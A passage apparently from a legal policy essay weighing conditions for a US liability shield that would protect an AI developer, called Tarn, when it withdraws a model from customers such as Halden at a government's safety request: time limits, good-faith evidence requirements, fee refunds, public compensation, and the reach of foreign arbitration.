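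Congress could limit these effects by attaching conditions, the simplest of which is a time limit. If the shield covered only the first two days, Halden would bear $200,000 of its losses, and Tarn would be liable for the remaining $1.8 million unless officials issued an order or the contract excused it. Two days might be enough for the laboratory to write up its findings and for Tarn to check them.

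A good-faith condition could require a written request that names the official and describes the danger. The 2008 telecoms law also required a written request, but the request only had to say that someone had called the activity lawful, which is easy to write in any letter. A stricter condition would require specific evidence, and would protect the developer only if it reasonably believed that evidence and had no narrower fix available. However, the more a judge has to examine, the less certain the developer can be of protection when it decides whether to comply.

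The law could also protect Tarn from claims for the cost of Halden's temporary staff while making it refund the fees. Tarn would then repay $300,000 for the 20 days, so it would not profit from a service it had switched off. This protection should not cover harm the model caused before the withdrawal, or developers could avoid liability for careless safety work by agreeing to a withdrawal request afterwards.

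If the government compensated customers, Halden would still have a remedy and Tarn would no longer have a reason to hesitate. Paying all 15 customers in full would cost taxpayers $30 million, a modest sum if the model was about to help someone poison a city's water. It would also make officials consider the cost of a mistaken request, as the compensation provision in Alex Sobel's British amendment might. But an agency with a tight budget could hesitate in a real emergency, so Congress would have to pay from a separate fund. Congress would also need a way to check claims, because customers would have an incentive to exaggerate their losses.

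A liability shield enacted by Congress might not protect companies abroad. Anthropic's customers in Britain and the European Economic Area have contracts with an Irish company, under Irish law, and take their disputes to an arbitrator in Dublin. That arbitrator could decide that a request from the US government, or even an order, does not excuse cutting off a hospital in Leeds.
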